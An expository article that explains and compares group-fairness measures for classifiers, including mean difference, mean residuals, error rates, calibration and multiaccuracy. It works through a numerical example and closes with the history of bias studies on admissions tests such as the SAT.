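# Average-score and residual measures of group bias in classifiers, and their relation to error-rate fairness

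## What the measures compute, on one worked example

A classifier is a computer program that sorts people or texts into categories, usually after training on past cases with known outcomes. Lenders use classifiers to predict who will repay a loan, courts use them to estimate which defendants police will arrest again, and websites use them to find abusive comments. A classifier shows group bias when it disadvantages people who share a race, sex, age or other protected trait. Analysts look for such bias by grouping people by that trait and comparing some statistic across the groups.

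Researchers disagree about which statistic to compare between groups. The simplest candidate is each group's average prediction. Another is the residual, which is the actual outcome minus the prediction. Many researchers instead compare how often the classifier makes each type of mistake. Even when all the calculations are correct, the same classifier can look biased against one group by its average predictions, biased against the other by its residuals, and unbiased by its error rates.

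### Scores, labels and thresholds

Most classifiers first produce a score, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the estimated chance of some outcome. Someone then turns the scores into decisions by picking a threshold, say 0.5, and treating every score above it as a yes. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that raising the threshold wrongly flags fewer people but misses more of those it should catch. A yes/no prediction counts as a score of 1 or 0, so any formula written for scores also works on decisions.

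The label is the recorded outcome used to check the prediction. It equals 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. People with a label of 1 are called positives and people with a label of 0 negatives, whether the outcome is good, such as a repaid loan, or bad, such as a tumor or an arrest. A group's base rate is the share of its members who are positives.

Some labels are more trustworthy than others. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) contrasts loan repayment, which the bank can observe, with past hiring decisions, where the label may reflect the prejudice of whoever did the hiring.

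In this example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people. Half of the people in A are positives, compared with 30% in B. A classifier predicts yes or no for each person. In both groups, it wrongly predicts yes for 20% of the negatives and no for 30% of the positives.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | 500 | 300 |
| – predicted yes | 350 | 210 |
| – predicted no | 150 | 90 |
| Negatives | 500 | 700 |
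| – predicted yes | 100 | 140 |
| – predicted no | 400 | 560 |
| All predicted yes | 450 | 350 |

In the formulas below, S is the score, Y is the label, and E[ ] is the expected value, or average. A vertical bar means "among".

### The mean difference

The mean difference, or difference in expected value, is the average score of one group minus that of the other:

E[S | A] − E[S | B] = 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10

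For yes/no predictions, the average score is the selection rate, the share of the group that gets a yes. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives the mean difference, which shows whether the classifier treats the two groups alike on average, regardless of their members' characteristics. Dividing the rates gives the impact ratio, here 0.78. Dividing the mean difference by the pooled standard deviation of the predictions, about 0.49, gives a standardized mean difference of about 0.21, which can be compared across scales.

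For yes/no predictions, a mean difference of zero is equivalent to demographic parity, the requirement that predictions be statistically independent of group. This equivalence does not hold for scores. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a widely used software package, explains that a score is independent of group when the same share of each group lies above every possible cut-off. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0 and half scores 1. The averages are equal, but at a cut-off of 0.6 nobody in the first group gets a yes and half of the second group does.

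Equal selection rates can also hide large differences in how carefully people are selected. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but diligently from one and carelessly from the other. In the worked example, if we leave A as it is and pick 450 people from B by lottery, the mean difference falls to zero. But the lottery selects 45% of B's negatives and rejects 55% of its positives, compared with 20% and 30% in A. Some of B's positives lose their place by chance, which the mean difference cannot detect.

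### Residuals

A residual is the label minus the score. Averaging it within a group gives the mean residual:

E[Y − S | A] = 0.50 − 0.45 = +0.05
E[Y − S | B] = 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05

A group's mean residual measures whether predictions run too low or too high for the group as a whole. In A, 500 people are positives but only 450 get a yes, so the classifier underpredicts. In B, it overpredicts, with 350 yeses for 300 positives. The residual difference subtracts one group's mean residual from the other's, in the same order as the mean difference, which gives 0.05 − (−0.05) = 0.10.

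The two groups' mean residuals can have the same sign. In an invented mortgage example from Bargh and colleagues, there are 6,000 older applicants, of whom a bank's classifier preselects 2,600 and 2,000 repay on time. Of the 2,000 younger applicants, it preselects 680 and 200 repay on time. The classifier overpredicts both groups, with mean residuals of −0.10 for older applicants and −0.24 for younger ones. The residual difference, older minus younger, is +0.14, which on its own might wrongly suggest that the classifier underpredicts the older group.

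Averaging also lets errors in opposite directions cancel. In the worked example, the classifier makes 250 wrong predictions in A, 150 too low and 100 too high, so the mean residual reflects only the difference of 50. A group could have a mean residual of zero even if many of its predictions were wrong.

Researchers now use the same idea under the name multiaccuracy. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall et al., 2025) defines it with the subtraction reversed (score minus label), multiplies by the group's share of the population, and takes the absolute value. Since A and B each make up half of the 2,000 people, this version gives 0.025 for both groups. Comparing figures across papers requires accounting for all three differences, and the sign cannot be recovered from the result.

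### Error rates and their generalized form

The false positive rate is the share of negatives who get a yes, and the false negative rate is the share of positives who get a no:

False positive rate = E[S | Y = 0], for yes/no S: 100/500 = 20% in A, 140/700 = 20% in B
False negative rate = 1 − E[S | Y = 1], for yes/no S: 150/500 = 30% in A, 90/300 = 30% in B

An error-rate gap is the rate in A minus the rate in B. Both gaps are zero, so the classifier satisfies equalized odds, Hardt and colleagues' name for the requirement that both error rates be the same in every group. Under equalized odds, two people with the same actual outcome run the same risk of a wrong prediction regardless of group. These rates are easy to misread because the denominator of the false positive rate is all negatives, not everyone who got a yes. Among people who got a yes, 22% are negatives in A and 40% in B, even though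 the false positive rates are equal.

Both formulas also work when S is a score, and they then give the generalized error rates. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, define the generalized false positive rate as the average score of the negatives and the generalized false negative rate as one minus the average score of the positives. When every score is 0 or 1, these are the ordinary error rates, so in the example they are again 0.20 and 0.30 in both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, make the same comparison under the names "balance for the negative class" and "balance for the positive class". They stress that it differs from comparing average scores over everybody. In the example, the average scores within each class are equal across the two groups, while the overall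 averages differ by 0.10.

### Calibration within groups

A score has calibration within groups if, among members of a group who get the same score, the share of positives equals that score:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = s and P(Y = 1 | S = s, B) = s, for every score s

Pleiss and colleagues illustrate calibration with 100 people who each score 0.6, of whom about 60 should turn out to be positives. If the share of positives at a given score differs between groups, a judge or loan officer who knows this has a reason to interpret the score differently depending on a person's group.

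The scores in the example are not calibrated in either group. Of the people scored 1, 78% are positives in A and 60% in B, but calibration requires 100% in both. Of the people scored 0, 27% are positives in A and 14% in B, but calibration requires 0%. Some error is expected, since a yes-or-no score is a poor estimate of a probability. The difference between the groups matters more. *Classification* shows that if the share of positives at each score is the same across groups, relabeling the scores, for instance replacing 1 with 0.7, can always make them calibrated. No single relabeling works here, because 1 would have to become 0.78 in A and 0.60 in B.

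Some authors use "calibration" to mean only that agreement between groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines it this way in its formula, but then explains a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance for anyone who has it, which is the stricter condition.

Multicalibration, the stricter version of multiaccuracy, checks each score separately, which also removes most of the cancellation in the mean residual. By the definition in Bharti and colleagues, group A's figure rises from 0.025 to 0.125, because the 100 wrong yeses and the 150 wrong noes add up instead of offsetting each other.

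### What each measure needs

| | A | B | A minus B | Needs labels? | Needs a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 | No | Only on decisions |
| Mean residual | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.10 | Yes | Only on decisions |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized false positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | Yes | No |
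| Generalized false negative rate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Positives among those scored 1 | 78% | 60% | 18 points | Yes | No |
| Positives among those scored 0 | 27% | 14% | 13 points | Yes | No |

Only the mean difference can be computed without labels. This is a large practical advantage, because a lender, for example, has no labels for the applicants it turned away and never learns whether they would have repaid. Bargh and colleagues give this as one reason legal and professional frameworks favor comparing selection rates. One of their examples is the assessment framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which calls for checking whether a group's share of the people selected for closer investigation matches its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues prove that this is the same test as equal selection rates. In the worked example, B makes up 50% of the people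 and 44% of the yeses.

Without labels, nobody can tell whether a gap in selection reflects a real difference in outcomes, a flaw in the classifier, or some of each. Labels don't settle the question either if they are themselves biased. Suppose the 300 recorded positives in B should have been 400, because someone unfairly turned down 100 qualified people. A classifier that reproduced the record perfectly would have zero residuals and zero error rates, but it would also reproduce all of that unfairness.

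*Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) points out that a continuous score induces an infinite set of yes/no classifiers, one for each threshold. An error-rate gap therefore depends on both the score and the threshold. The mean difference and the mean residual can be computed on either scores or decisions, and the results can differ. Suppose that the predictions in the example came from a score of 0.7 for everyone who got a yes and 0.3 for everyone else. Any threshold from 0.3 up to just below 0.7 yields the same decisions as before. But the average scores are 0.48 in A and 0.44 in B, so the mean difference computed on scores is 0.04 instead of 0.10. The mean residuals become +0.02 and −0.14, and the residual difference grows to 0.16. A reported mean difference is therefore of little use unless the report states whether it was computed on scores or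 decisions.

Generalized error rates don't require choosing a threshold, but they can be equal when the ordinary error rates are not. Suppose every negative in one group scores 0.2, while in the other group a fifth of the negatives score 1 and the rest score 0. The generalized false positive rate is 0.20 in both groups, but at a threshold of 0.5 the ordinary false positive rates are 0% and 20%. According to Hardt and colleagues, error rates are guaranteed to be equal at every threshold if the whole distribution of scores, not just its average, is independent of group among people with the same label.

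### What the sign of a gap means

A mean difference of +0.10 means that group A gets higher scores on average. Whether that is good for A depends on what happens to people with high scores. According to Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, discrimination can occur only where one outcome is better to receive than another.

If the example describes lending, a positive is someone who repays and a yes is a loan. By the mean difference, B is worse off because its members get fewer loans. By the residuals, A is worse off because 500 of its members would repay but it receives only 450 loans, while B receives 350 loans for 300 such people. If the same numbers describe a court's risk tool, where a positive is someone whom police arrest again and a yes means detention, both results are reversed. A is now worse off by the mean difference because the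 tool flags more of its members. B is worse off by the residuals because the tool flags 350 of its members, but police later arrest only 300 members of B.

The harmful type of error also switches. A creditworthy applicant suffers from a false negative, and a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble suffers from a false positive. In lending, either type can be the harmful one, since many credit models predict default and so make the bad outcome the "positive" one. *Classification* calls this a frequent source of confusion.

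Software and papers add a further complication by subtracting in different orders, or by building in an assumption about which outcome is good:

- Holistic AI's *Equality of Outcome metrics* calls the mean difference the "average score spread" and subtracts the privileged group's average from the unprivileged group's. It reads a value below 0 as a disadvantage to the unprivileged group, which is right only where a high score helps.
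- IBM's *Statistical parity difference evaluation metric*, a documentation page from 2025, reads a value under 0 the other way, as higher benefits for the monitored group.
- FAccT's *De-biasing Classifiers with Themis-ml*, a conference tutorial, at least states its assumption that 1 is the beneficial outcome.
- Fairlearn reports the highest selection rate minus the lowest, so its figure has no sign at all and does not identify the group that came off worse.

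The order of subtraction changes even within Žliobaitė's survey. It defines the mean difference as the regular group minus the protected group, and the residual difference as the protected group minus the regular one, so a positive value of either points to discrimination against the protected group. If A is the regular group and B the protected one, the differences in the lending example are +0.10 and −0.10. Subtracting B from A in both measures, with residuals defined as label minus score, gives +0.10 for each. This makes the arithmetic easier, but readers have to remember that, wherever a high score helps, a positive mean difference favors A and a positive residual difference does not.

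### Early use of the mean difference

The mean difference has the longest history of these measures in computer science. Žliobaitė found it to be the most popular measure in early work on what was then called discrimination-aware data mining, citing six papers published between 2009 and 2013. Some of these papers used other names for it, such as "discrimination score". It was probably popular partly because it applies to historical data as readily as to a model. In the worked example, the mean difference in the labels is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20, twice the gap in the predictions.

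Žliobaitė still had reservations about the mean difference. Its largest possible value depends on how many people get a yes and on the group sizes. In the example there are 800 yeses, so even if all of them went to A the difference could not exceed 0.80. The survey recommends dividing by that maximum, which gives 0.125. It also advises sorting people into comparable strata before applying any such measure, rather than treating everyone in a mixed population as equally qualified. The size of a gap alone does not show whether it is statistically significant. With 1,000 people per group, a difference of 0.10 is more than four standard errors from zero, but with 50 per group it would be only about one.

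The residual difference came later. In 2013 Calders and colleagues proposed equal average residuals as a condition for a regression model to meet, and Žliobaitė suggested, with a caution, using the size of the violation as a measure. If everybody in the example gets a score of 0.5, the residual difference is 0.20, although the model has treated all 2,000 people identically. Later work, such as *Rank-Based Multi-task Learning for Fair Regression* (2020), has nonetheless reported the two measures together.

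Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds in 2016 largely because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity. They objected that demographic parity allows a decision-maker to accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as in the lottery above, and that it can rule out a classifier that makes no mistakes. In the worked example, such a classifier would accept 500 people in A and 300 in B, for a mean difference of 0.20, twice that of the classifier that misclassifies 480 people.

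## How the measures constrain one another

In the worked example, the mean difference of 0.10 and the residual difference of 0.10 add up to 0.20, which is the gap between the two groups' base rates. This happens with every classifier. Since a residual is the label minus the score, a group's average score plus its mean residual equals its average label, which is the base rate:

E[S | A] + E[Y − S | A] = E[Y | A]
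E[S | B] + E[Y − S | B] = E[Y | B]

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

mean difference + residual difference = base-rate gap

The identity holds for scores as well as decisions. With scores of 0.7 and 0.3 in place of yes and no, the example has a mean difference of 0.04 and a residual difference of 0.16, which again add up to 0.20. The identity also holds when the labels aren't 0 or 1. If a model predicts college grades, the two differences add up to the gap between the groups' average grades.

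Both differences can therefore be zero only if the base rates are equal. Otherwise, lowering one by 0.05 raises the other by 0.05. Suppose we change the classifier to predict yes for 400 people in each group. The mean difference is now zero, but the mean residuals are 0.50 − 0.40 = +0.10 in A and 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 in B, so the residual difference is 0.20, the full gap in base rates.

Equal selection rates also set a minimum number of mistakes. With 500 positives and only 400 yeses in A, at least 100 positives must get a no. In B, at least 100 negatives must get a yes. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) restates a general theorem by Zhao and Gordon that if two groups have the same selection rate, their overall error rates must add up to at least the base-rate gap. In this example, the minimum error rate is 10% in each group. The theorem follows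 from the identity because the share of wrong predictions in a group is at least the size of its mean residual.

Some philosophers would give up equal averages and keep equal residuals. In 2022 Eva proposed base rate tracking, which requires the gap between two groups' average scores to match the gap between their base rates, or equivalently, a residual difference of zero. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Eva considers it at least a necessary condition of fairness. The reasoning is that any difference in how an algorithm treats two groups needs a matching difference in how the groups behave, so a lender should not treat white applicants as much safer than black applicants unless white applicants default much less often.

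*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that this reasoning takes for granted which group matters. Everyone belongs to many groups with different base rates, and a group's base rate applies to a person only if that group is the right one to compare them with.

### Equal means and balanced residuals in regression

Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) were the first to build constraints of this kind into linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of a person's characteristics. Ordinary linear regression chooses the weights that minimize the squared error. They derived the weights that minimize it under a constraint on either the groups' average predictions or their average residuals. They reported that the method worked in tests on predicting crime and removing differences between batches of data.

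The identity means that no model can equalize both averages when the groups' average outcomes differ. Calders and colleagues reduced this conflict by setting aside the part of the gap that legitimate characteristics explain. According to Žliobaitė, they used people's other characteristics to estimate how likely each person was to belong to the protected group, sorted people into five bands by that estimate, and compared the groups within each band. The identity still applies within a band, but the gap in outcomes there may be much smaller than in the whole population.

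*Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) counts this work among methods that impose only a limited form of independence between predictions and group, because it constrains a few averages. The paper's own method makes the whole distribution of predictions independent of group.

Žliobaitė's caution about using the residual difference as a measure rests on two cases. Both are easy to understand if we rearrange the identity:

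residual difference = base-rate gap − mean difference

If a model perfectly predicts labels distorted by past discrimination, its mean difference equals the gap in the labels, so its residual difference is zero.

The other is a model that gives everyone the regular group's average outcome, which is 0.5 in the example. Its mean difference is zero, so the entire gap in the labels shows up as a residual difference. With A as the regular group, Žliobaitė's formula gives −0.20, and the negative sign suggests that the model favors B. That reading is seriously wrong if the labels understate B's true outcomes.

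Any bias in the recorded base-rate gap shifts the residual difference by the same amount. Suppose again that 100 qualified people in B were unfairly recorded as negatives, so that B really has 400 positives. The original classifier's mean residuals are +0.05 in A and −0.05 in B when computed from the recorded labels, but +0.05 in both groups when computed from the true outcomes. The residual difference is then zero, while the mean difference stays at 0.10 because it does not use labels.

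### How misses and false alarms cancel

For yes/no predictions, a residual can take only three values. It is +1 for a miss (a positive who gets a no), −1 for a false alarm (a negative who gets a yes), and 0 for a correct prediction. A group's mean residual is therefore its misses minus its false alarms, divided by its size. If p is the base rate, misses make up p × false negative rate of the group, and false alarms make up (1 − p) × false positive rate:

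mean residual = p × false negative rate − (1 − p) × false positive rate

A: 0.5 × 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 = +0.05
B: 0.3 × 0.30 − 0.7 × 0.20 = −0.05

The same formula holds for scores with generalized error rates, because the average residual among positives is the generalized false negative rate and the average residual among negatives is minus the generalized false positive rate. Pleiss and colleagues prove that the two products on the right are equal for a calibrated score, so a group's possible pairs of error rates lie on a straight line whose slope depends only on the base rate. A mean residual of zero is enough for this by the formula, even if the score is not calibrated.

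Many different classifiers lie on that line. The table gives one for A and two for B, all with a mean residual of zero.

| | Yeses | Misses | False alarms | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 150 | 150 | 30% | 30% |
| Group B | 300 | 105 | 105 | 15% | 35% |
| Group B, less accurate | 300 | 210 | 210 | 30% | 70% |

In the first two rows, neither group is underpredicted or overpredicted, but the false positive rate in A is twice that in B. The mean difference is 0.20, equal to the gap in base rates.

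The third row is much worse for B. Its positives and negatives both have a 30% chance of a yes, the same as if 300 people were chosen from B at random. The residual difference between A and this version of B is still zero.

A predictor can even be wrong about everyone and still have a mean residual of zero. *Panprediction* (2025) gives an example in which half the population are certain positives, half are certain negatives, and the predictor predicts the opposite outcome for everyone. In group A, this would mean 500 misses and 500 false alarms.

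Agarwal and colleagues also study bounded group loss, a condition from earlier work that avoids the cancellation. It requires the average prediction error in every group to stay below a chosen limit, and errors in opposite directions add up. If error is the share of wrong predictions, the three rows of the table have errors of 30%, 21% and 42%. A limit of 35% would rule out the lottery and allow the other two.

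### What equal error rates imply

Suppose now that both groups have the same false positive rate f and the same false negative rate n. In a group with base rate p, the yeses consist of the positives the classifier catches and the negatives it wrongly flags:

average score = p(1 − n) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − n − f)

When we subtract one group's average from the other's, the first f cancels. The residual difference is whatever remains of the base-rate gap:

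mean difference = (1 − n − f) × base-rate gap
residual difference = (n + f) × base-rate gap

In the original example, n + f = 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, so half of the 0.20 base-rate gap appears as the mean difference and half as the residual difference, 0.10 each. If both error rates were 10%, the mean difference would be 0.16 and the residual difference 0.04.

Equalized odds thus implies a residual difference unless the base rates are equal or n + f is zero, meaning every prediction is correct. Making the classifier more accurate shrinks the residual difference but widens the mean difference. Zhao and colleagues prove that a classifier with equal error rates never has a larger mean difference than a perfect classifier, and the formula gives exactly how much smaller it is.

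The derivation also holds for scores, with generalized error rates. It shows an exception to Kleinberg and colleagues' remark that equal average scores are inconsistent with equal generalized error rates when base rates differ. The two are compatible if n + f = 1, because positives and negatives then get the same average score. Giving everybody a score of 0.5 meets this condition, but it doesn't help distinguish positives from negatives.

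### The impossibility theorem

The best-known result in this area is due to Kleinberg and colleagues, who prove it with little more than counting. A score can be calibrated within groups and have the same generalized false positive rate and the same generalized false negative rate across groups only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

Take a group of N people, of whom M are positives. If the score is calibrated, then among people with the same score, the scores add up to the number of positives. Ten people who score 0.6, for example, have scores totaling 6 and include six positives. Summing over all the scores, the group's total score is M. If x is the average score of its negatives and y the average score of its positives, then:

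(N − M)x + My = M

Dividing by N turns this into (1 − p)x + py = p. Equal generalized error rates mean that x and y are the same in both groups, so in the example they have to satisfy two equations at once:

A: 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5
B: 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, where every negative scores 0 and every positive scores 1. With equal base rates, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions.

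In this argument, Kleinberg and colleagues use calibration only to show that the total score equals the number of positives. This means that the mean residual is zero, which is a much weaker condition than calibration. In the first two rows of the table above, both groups have a mean residual of zero, but the share of people with a yes who are positives is 70% in A and 65% in B, whereas calibration would require 100% in both. Requiring the two mean residuals to be equal, even if they aren't zero, is enough to produce the conflict, because under equal error rates they differ by (n + f) times the base-rate gap.

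Settling for approximate fairness does not help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Under the formula above, if error rates are equal across groups and base rates differ by 0.20, keeping the residual difference to 0.02 requires n + f to be at most 0.10, for instance false positive and false negative rates of 5% each.

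The theorem does not determine which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one. It explains how both sides in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts which defendants will reoffend, could cite accurate statistics. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) try to avoid this conflict by weakening calibration to a criterion called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, which is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. By the same formula, any criterion compatible with equalized odds in those nontrivial cases must allow a residual difference.

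### Multiaccuracy: small residuals in many groups

Subgroups of A can have nonzero mean residuals even when the mean residual for A is zero. Suppose that A in the first row of the table consists of 500 women and 500 men, and that the women account for 100 of the 150 misses and 50 of the 150 false alarms. The women's mean residual is then +0.10 and the men's is −0.10.

Multiaccuracy addresses this by requiring near-zero mean residuals in every one of a long list of groups, which may overlap. Someone might check women, people over 60, women over 60, and so on. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, write the condition as

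|E[c(X)(Y − S)]| ≤ τ for every group c

where X stands for a person's characteristics, c(X) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and τ is the tolerance. Because the average runs over the whole population, a small group can have a large mean residual and still pass. With τ = 0.01, a group that makes up 2% of the population could have a mean residual of 0.50.

*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes how Hébert-Johnson and colleagues first built such a predictor in 2018. Their algorithm starts by predicting 0 for everyone. It then finds a group on the list whose residual is too large, shifts that group's predictions, and repeats. Correcting one group can disturb an overlapping group, but the process must end because each correction reduces the mean squared error by at least an amount proportional to the square of the tolerance. Halving the tolerance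 can therefore require up to four times as many corrections.

Auditors often have to guess who belongs to which group, for instance from surnames. Bharti and colleagues show that the violation for a true group is at most the violation for the guessed group plus a term that depends only on the people whose membership was guessed wrong. For scores between 0 and 1, that term is at most those people's share of the population. If surnames give the wrong group for 5% of people, a measured violation of 0.01 guarantees only that the true violation is at most 0.06.

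Casacuberta and colleagues find that multiaccuracy alone is a weak guarantee. If some yes/no rule on the list matches the labels for 90% of people, thresholding a multiaccurate score at 0.5 is guaranteed to give the right decision for only 80%. If the best rule is right for 75%, the guarantee drops to 50%, no better than a coin toss. They also construct a case in which a rule is right for 75% of people but the multiaccurate score contains no information about the labels.

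Adding calibration over the whole population fixes this, even without calibration inside each group, and makes the decisions at least as accurate as the best rule on the list. Casacuberta and colleagues call this combination, calibrated multiaccuracy, the "Goldilocks zone" between multiaccuracy and full multicalibration. It is also practical, because common methods such as least-squares regression already produce multiaccurate predictions for the characteristics they use, and standard software can calibrate the result.

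Until recently, nobody had shown that calibrated multiaccuracy needs less data than multicalibration. In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) showed that reducing the permitted error tenfold requires about 1,000 times as much data for multicalibration and about 316 times as much for calibrated multiaccuracy. These figures ignore logarithmic factors and assume that the list of groups is not too long.

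The lower figure requires a predictor that uses randomness. Without randomness, the factor is at least about 464. The method of Lu and colleagues first learns a score with small residuals, then randomly rounds it to one of two nearby values. The rounding keeps the average the same, so the groups' residuals don't change. But two people with identical characteristics can receive different scores, which many would consider unfair in itself.

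All of these theoretical results still depend on the labels. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) shows that multiaccuracy is equivalent to a form of agnostic learning, the task of learning from labels that no available rule fits perfectly. This follows from rearranging the definition of multiaccuracy, which requires the predictions to agree with each rule on the list nearly as well as the labels do. If one of those rules describes the true outcomes and the labels are a corrupted version of them, multiaccuracy guarantees only that the predictions are about as close to the truth as the labels are.

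### The ratio of false positives to false negatives

A mean residual of zero means that a group has as many misses as false alarms. In terms of rates, p × false negative rate = (1 − p) × false positive rate, which rearranges to:

false positive rate / false negative rate = p / (1 − p)

The ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate is 0.5/0.5 = 1 in A and 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 in B, for both the accurate version of B and the lottery. Zero residuals therefore give both groups the same ratio of the number of false positives to the number of false negatives, but when base rates differ, the ratio of the rates must differ too. In the original classifier, the ratio of the rates is 20/30 = 0.67 in both groups, but the ratio of the numbers is 100/150 = 0.67 in A and 140/90 = 1.56 in B.

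In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that the ratio of the error rates matters morally. The argument starts from the difference between believing something and acting on it. Hellman describes a doctor who recommended rabies shots for a baby after someone found a bat in the house. The doctor thought an infection very unlikely, but an untreated one would have been fatal. How to act on a prediction depends on how harmful each type of error would be as well as on how likely the prediction is to be true.

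A decision-maker can express this weighing of harms as a required level of confidence, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt, or as an acceptable ratio of errors, as in the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If juries needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants but only a balance of probabilities to convict black ones, this would clearly be unequal treatment. Hellman argues that applying a different ratio of errors to each race is also unequal treatment, because the ratio is another way of stating the same rule.

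Hellman concedes that the observed ratio is an imperfect sign of the rule. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, courts applying the usual standard of proof would free far more than ten for every one they convicted, because the evidence against most would be weak. Two groups can likewise face the same standard and end up with different ratios because their members' risks differ. So Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason for suspicion, which should prompt people to check whether the data are biased against one group and whether the algorithm is compounding an earlier injustice, for example by penalizing people for leaving school early when the schools available to them were bad.

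Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* tests the ratio and nine other criteria on a case designed to contain no unfairness. Each person gets a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and goes to one of two rooms at random. The algorithm uses the label as its score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins labeled 0.75 and 8 have coins labeled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labeled 0.6 and 10 have coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, 10 of the 20 coins in each room land heads.

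| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 | 10 |
| Actual heads | 10 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Ratio of the rates | 3 | 1 |
| Mean residual of scores | 0 | 0 |
| Mean residual of predictions | −0.10 | 0 |

The ratios, error rates and selection rates all differ between the rooms, although the algorithm ignores the rooms and no other method could predict better. The scores are calibrated and have a mean residual of zero in both rooms, but converting them into yes/no predictions produces a residual of −0.10 in room A. So the example also counts against the view that fairness requires decisions to have equal residuals.

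This shows that fairness does not require equal ratios, which Hellman had not claimed. Hedden accepts that an unequal ratio may be some evidence of unfairness, with a strength that depends on how many clear and borderline cases each group contains. He also acknowledges that rooms are unlike races, since nobody has been oppressed for being in room A. They still disagree about how much an unequal ratio adds to what people already know. When a classifier has zero residuals in both groups, the base rates alone determine the ratio, so it adds no information about the classifier. In that case, Hellman's two questions, whether the data are accurate and whether they reflect past injustice, are about the base rates.

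## Admissions tests: do they predict the same grades for every group?

Computer scientists began using residuals to measure bias around 2013, but researchers who study admissions tests had been doing so since the 1960s. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred universities that receive federal money from discriminating by race. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) reports that people immediately began asking whether the tests used to select students and workers broke the new law. Colleges could check because they knew each student's grades a year after admission. Here the score is a predicted grade average and the label is the average the student earned. Both run from 0 to about 4 instead of from 0 to 1.

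### Cleary's rule

T. Anne Cleary, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, gave the field its standard definition of bias in *Test Bias* (1968). Her definition uses the common regression line, which is the straight line that best predicts college grades from test scores for all students taken together. A test is biased for a group, in her sense, if the line's predictions for that group's members are consistently too high or too low. Cleary thought the word "unfair" applied particularly when they were too low.

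A test passes Cleary's rule only if regressing grades on test scores gives the same line for each group. Students with equal test scores then earn equal grades on average, whichever group they belong to. This is stricter than requiring a mean residual of zero for each group, because opposite errors for a group's strongest and weakest students can cancel out. The corresponding requirement for a classifier is that the share of positives at each score is the same across groups.

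Other researchers had suggested that the SAT might not predict the grades of Black students at integrated colleges. In the 1966 version of the study, Cleary explains that this was hard to test because most colleges kept no record of race and some had too few Black students to analyze. At one of the three colleges in the study, two people independently classified students by race from their identification photographs, a third settled disagreements, and Cleary checked the result against a list from the NAACP, a civil rights organization. Cleary compared the Black students with a random sample of white students and with white students in the same curriculum and class.

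Cleary found no significant difference between the lines at the two eastern colleges. At the third, in the southwest, the common line overpredicted Black students' grades, so by Cleary's definition the SAT was slightly biased in their favor. Three colleges were too few to draw conclusions about the whole country. Temp (1971) extended the comparison to 13 colleges in *Test Bias*, looking particularly for cases where a formula that suited white students would underpredict Black students' grades. Cole reviewed this and similar studies in *Bias in Selection* and called such cases very rare.

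### The gaps in recent data

The College Board, which owns the SAT, still runs essentially the same check. In *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT*, Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019) used the records of 223,858 first-year students at 171 four-year colleges. They fitted a separate line for each college, so that strict grading at one would not distort the results at another, and averaged the residuals by group. They did this using SAT scores, high school grades, and both together. The residuals below are in grade points, where one point is the difference between a B and an A.

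| | Students | Actual average | Residual, SAT | Residual, high school grades | Residual, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 126,778 | 3.11 | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| Men | 97,080 | 2.91 | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Asian | 25,209 | 3.17 | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Black | 16,004 | 2.68 | −0.13 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Hispanic | 47,175 | 2.84 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| White | 122,750 | 3.12 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.03 |

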